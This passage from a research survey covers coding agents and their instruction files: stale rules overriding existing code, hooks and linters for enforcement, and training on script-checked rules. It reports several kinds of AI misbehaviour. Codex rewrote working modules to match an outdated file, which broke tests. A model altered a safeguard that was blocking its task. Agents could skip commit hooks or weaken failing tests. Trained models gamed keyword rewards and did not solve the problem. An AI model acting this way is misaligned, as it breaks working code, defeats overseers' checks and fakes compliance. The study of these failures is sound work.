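The project's code reaches the model as tool output, below the context file. This ordering causes trouble when the code has changed and the file hasn't. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of instruction files for AI had never changed after the first commit. An unchanged file may still be correct, but another survey, of 356 public projects, found that 23.0% had files that referred to code that no longer existed.

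Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the context file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might prescribe `print` where the code used logging. They used 16 kinds of convention and included both directions of each, so a model's own preference couldn't decide the result. Each project came with a request for a feature that required four or five choices between the conventions. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, attempted every project twice in each of two conditions, for 320 runs.

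The conditions differed by one sentence in the user's personal instruction file. That sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency.

| Result | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex, without the sentence | Codex, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
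| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Without the sentence, the two agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. With it, they followed the code in 91.4%. In 20 runs, Codex had also changed working modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

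The fault here was following a written rule too closely. Claude Code detected that the file and the code disagreed but still treated the code as wrong. A team that measured only compliance with the context file would have scored both agents highly.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction hierarchy, which fits the results but isn't the only explanation. The existing code contained examples and no orders, so an agent might follow an explicit order over a pattern even if it doesn't rank sources. Delivering the outdated rule as tool output would help distinguish the two explanations.

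The added sentence also has a drawback that the study didn't measure, because the file was the outdated source in every project. Teams often write a rule because they want to change what the code does now. If the web shop's older modules still use `print` and the team has just adopted logging, the same sentence would lead the agent to write more `print`. A safer version might tell the agent to report the conflict and ask, though this would interrupt the developer.

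*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes an earlier test of instruction conflicts in which stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little. Xu and Wu's sentence may have worked better because it settled one specific kind of conflict, or because the models were newer.

Outdated commands and paths do less damage than outdated conventions. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes agents that try an outdated command, get an error, recover and still deliver a correct fix. But an agent that uses the wrong logging convention gets no error.

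### Reminders and feedback during the work

An agent many steps into a task may not follow even a current, well-worded rule if nothing reminds it of the rule. General reminders often help little. Returning to the brief barely helped two of the three models in DriftBench, and a general reminder did little for a small model in SCAR-Bench. Putting the specific rule next to the request prevented most of that small model's violations.

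Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZORO*, applied this idea to coding. Their software rewrites the agent's plan so that each step lists the rules that apply to it. Before the agent can move on, it must submit evidence, such as code and tests, that it followed each one. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 nine substantial programming tasks, once in each of four conditions, and two software engineers graded the results:

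| Condition | Rules followed |
|---|---|
| Rules in AGENTS.md only | 51% |
| Agent also marks each step as complete | 55% |
| Plan also lists the rules for each step | 68% |
| Agent must also submit evidence for each rule | 80% |

Listing the rules at each step and demanding evidence contributed about equally. Compliance with rules about the process, such as running a migration after changing the database structure, rose the most, from 35% to 87%. Compliance with rules about the code itself rose from 59% to 75%. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents can already pick up many of these code rules from the surrounding code.

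The full system used about four times as many tokens. The researchers wrote the two test projects and their rules, and nine sessions per condition is a small sample. Some of the remaining failures came from rules with loopholes, which the agent followed literally without doing what the rule's author meant.

Feedback after a violation adds less overhead, because none is needed when the agent complies. In RepoComplianceBench, one message led agents to complete nearly every check they had skipped, but to correct few violations of a ban on AI contributions. This approach requires detecting the violation first, which the researchers' own checks did in that test.

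### Checks outside the model

Ordinary software can do the detecting. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the agent loop, such as before every tool call. When a hook blocks a call, the model receives the hook's message instead of the result and can try again (*YUL*, 2026). Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes hooks as deterministic control because they always run, without relying on the model to choose to run them. Hooks also sit outside the context window, so compaction can't remove them. Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenHands, Cursor and Windsurf also have hooks, according to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026).

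The web shop's team could enforce its three rules like this:

| Rule | Check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use the logging module, never print | A linter runs after each edit and rejects any call to `print` | The agent writes to the screen in another way, or reports nothing |
| Run the tests before committing | A commit hook runs the tests and cancels the commit if any fail | The agent skips the hook with a command option, or weakens a failing test |
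| Do not edit the migrations folder | A hook blocks edits to files in that folder | The agent changes a file through a shell command |

The linter enforces only half of the logging rule, because it can find a `print` but can't detect that a function should have recorded a failure and didn't. The team can rerun the tests on a server, where the agent can't skip them, before accepting the change.

Anthropic's example of a write block compares the path of each file the agent wants to edit with a list of protected patterns. It covers only the tools for editing and writing files, so a shell command could still change a migration. Making the migrations folder read-only for the agent's user account prevents this too, as long as the agent can't change the permission. The checks themselves need the same protection, since GPT-6 Astra once altered a safeguard that blocked its task.

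A team should also test a hook by trying to break the rule. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) had to withdraw a claim of mechanical enforcement because the hook in the published tool had crashed on every call and blocked nothing.

Even with enforcement, the migrations rule still conflicts with the gift note. The agent must now find an existing column, or stop and tell the developer that the feature needs a new migration. The team probably wants it to stop, but stopping counts as a failure on a benchmark that measures only finished features.

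Enforcement had large effects in SCAR-Bench, where STAR-Guard combined it with a specific reminder, and in BS-Bench, where Shin removed the batch tool.

Many rules don't allow such a check. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules, sorts those rules by how it can check them. A program checks simple ones, such as a word limit, and a language model judges those that depend on meaning. If a rule is clear but no check proves reliable, the system keeps it in the context as guidance. It doesn't use ambiguous rules.

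Estimates of how many rules a program can check depend on which rules the researchers start from. Voria and colleagues obtained scripts for only 28% of the candidate instructions in their context files. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) reports checks for all 823 mandatory rules in its benchmark, but excludes 166 rules that were only recommendations. Accuracy matters more in a hook than in a study, because a faulty hook stops an agent from doing correct work rather than just distorting an average.

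Enforcing only some of the rules in software can still help a lot. In the earlier example, an agent has 13 independent rules and follows each one 80% of the time. If software guaranteed eight of them, only five would depend on the agent, and the chance of following all 13 would rise from about 5% to 0.8^5, or about 33%.

### Training on rules that a script can check

Scripts can also supply the reward in training. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave models ordinary requests with up to six added rules, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The model wrote 16 answers to each request, and a script scored each answer with

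reward = w_1·v_1 + … + w_n·v_n

where v_i is the result for rule i and w_i is its weight. Training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

To see whether the skill carried over, they tested the models on IFBench, whose rule types didn't appear in training. They also used AlpacaEval 2, a general test of answer quality. These are the results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

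| Version | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for following the rules | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for following the rules and for answer quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training improved compliance even with unfamiliar rules, but the answers got worse. One prompt included a word problem about a flower shop and required certain keywords and highlighted sections in the answer. The model kept repeating the highlighted keywords and never solved the problem.

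The last row shows an attempt to correct this. An answer that followed the rules earned an extra point if a second model rated it highly and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the quality. Pyatkin and colleagues call the resulting loss in rule-following slight, but on unfamiliar rules the model kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points it had gained.

The trade-off may be avoidable. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) added a different bonus, based on calibrated likelihoods. In models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the bonus improved IFBench scores while keeping answer quality near or above its earlier level.

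Checking whether an agent followed its rules often takes more judgment than a keyword check allows. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained models with rewards from a judge model that applied checklists written by experts. Training a small model on 1,000 single requests raised its score on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, by 10.1 points. In a separate experiment, they trained a model as an agent in a simulated company, and its score on τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, rose by 7.4 points. The gain in tool use came from training with tools, so the study doesn't show that training on single requests would improve tool use. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of training data.

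*CM2* (2026) also uses checklists as rewards for agents, with a language model simulating the tools. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports a training stage for a model that had already learned to code. The stage used 14,000 requests with responses checked by scripts, and conversations in which the user challenges the system prompt. Five of six test scores rose by 3 to 25 points, and the sixth fell by about one point. However, the stage trained the model on conversations, not coding sessions.

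The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the case most similar to the gift-note task. Reinforcement learning tended to make the coding models lose the ability to follow the system prompt unless earlier training had covered it. In more than half of the tasks, the model earned no reward because it had broken a rule before its code was scored. This supports the argument that training for results can weaken rule-following, although the report gives no before-and-after figures.

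The developers responded by adding generated rules to the coding tasks, such as limits on which tools the agent could use, and training the models on examples in which the agent followed the rules and solved the task. In internal tests, the models then followed more rules and solved more tasks. The test rules came from the same generator as the training rules, so the gain may be smaller for rules that a team writes for its own project.
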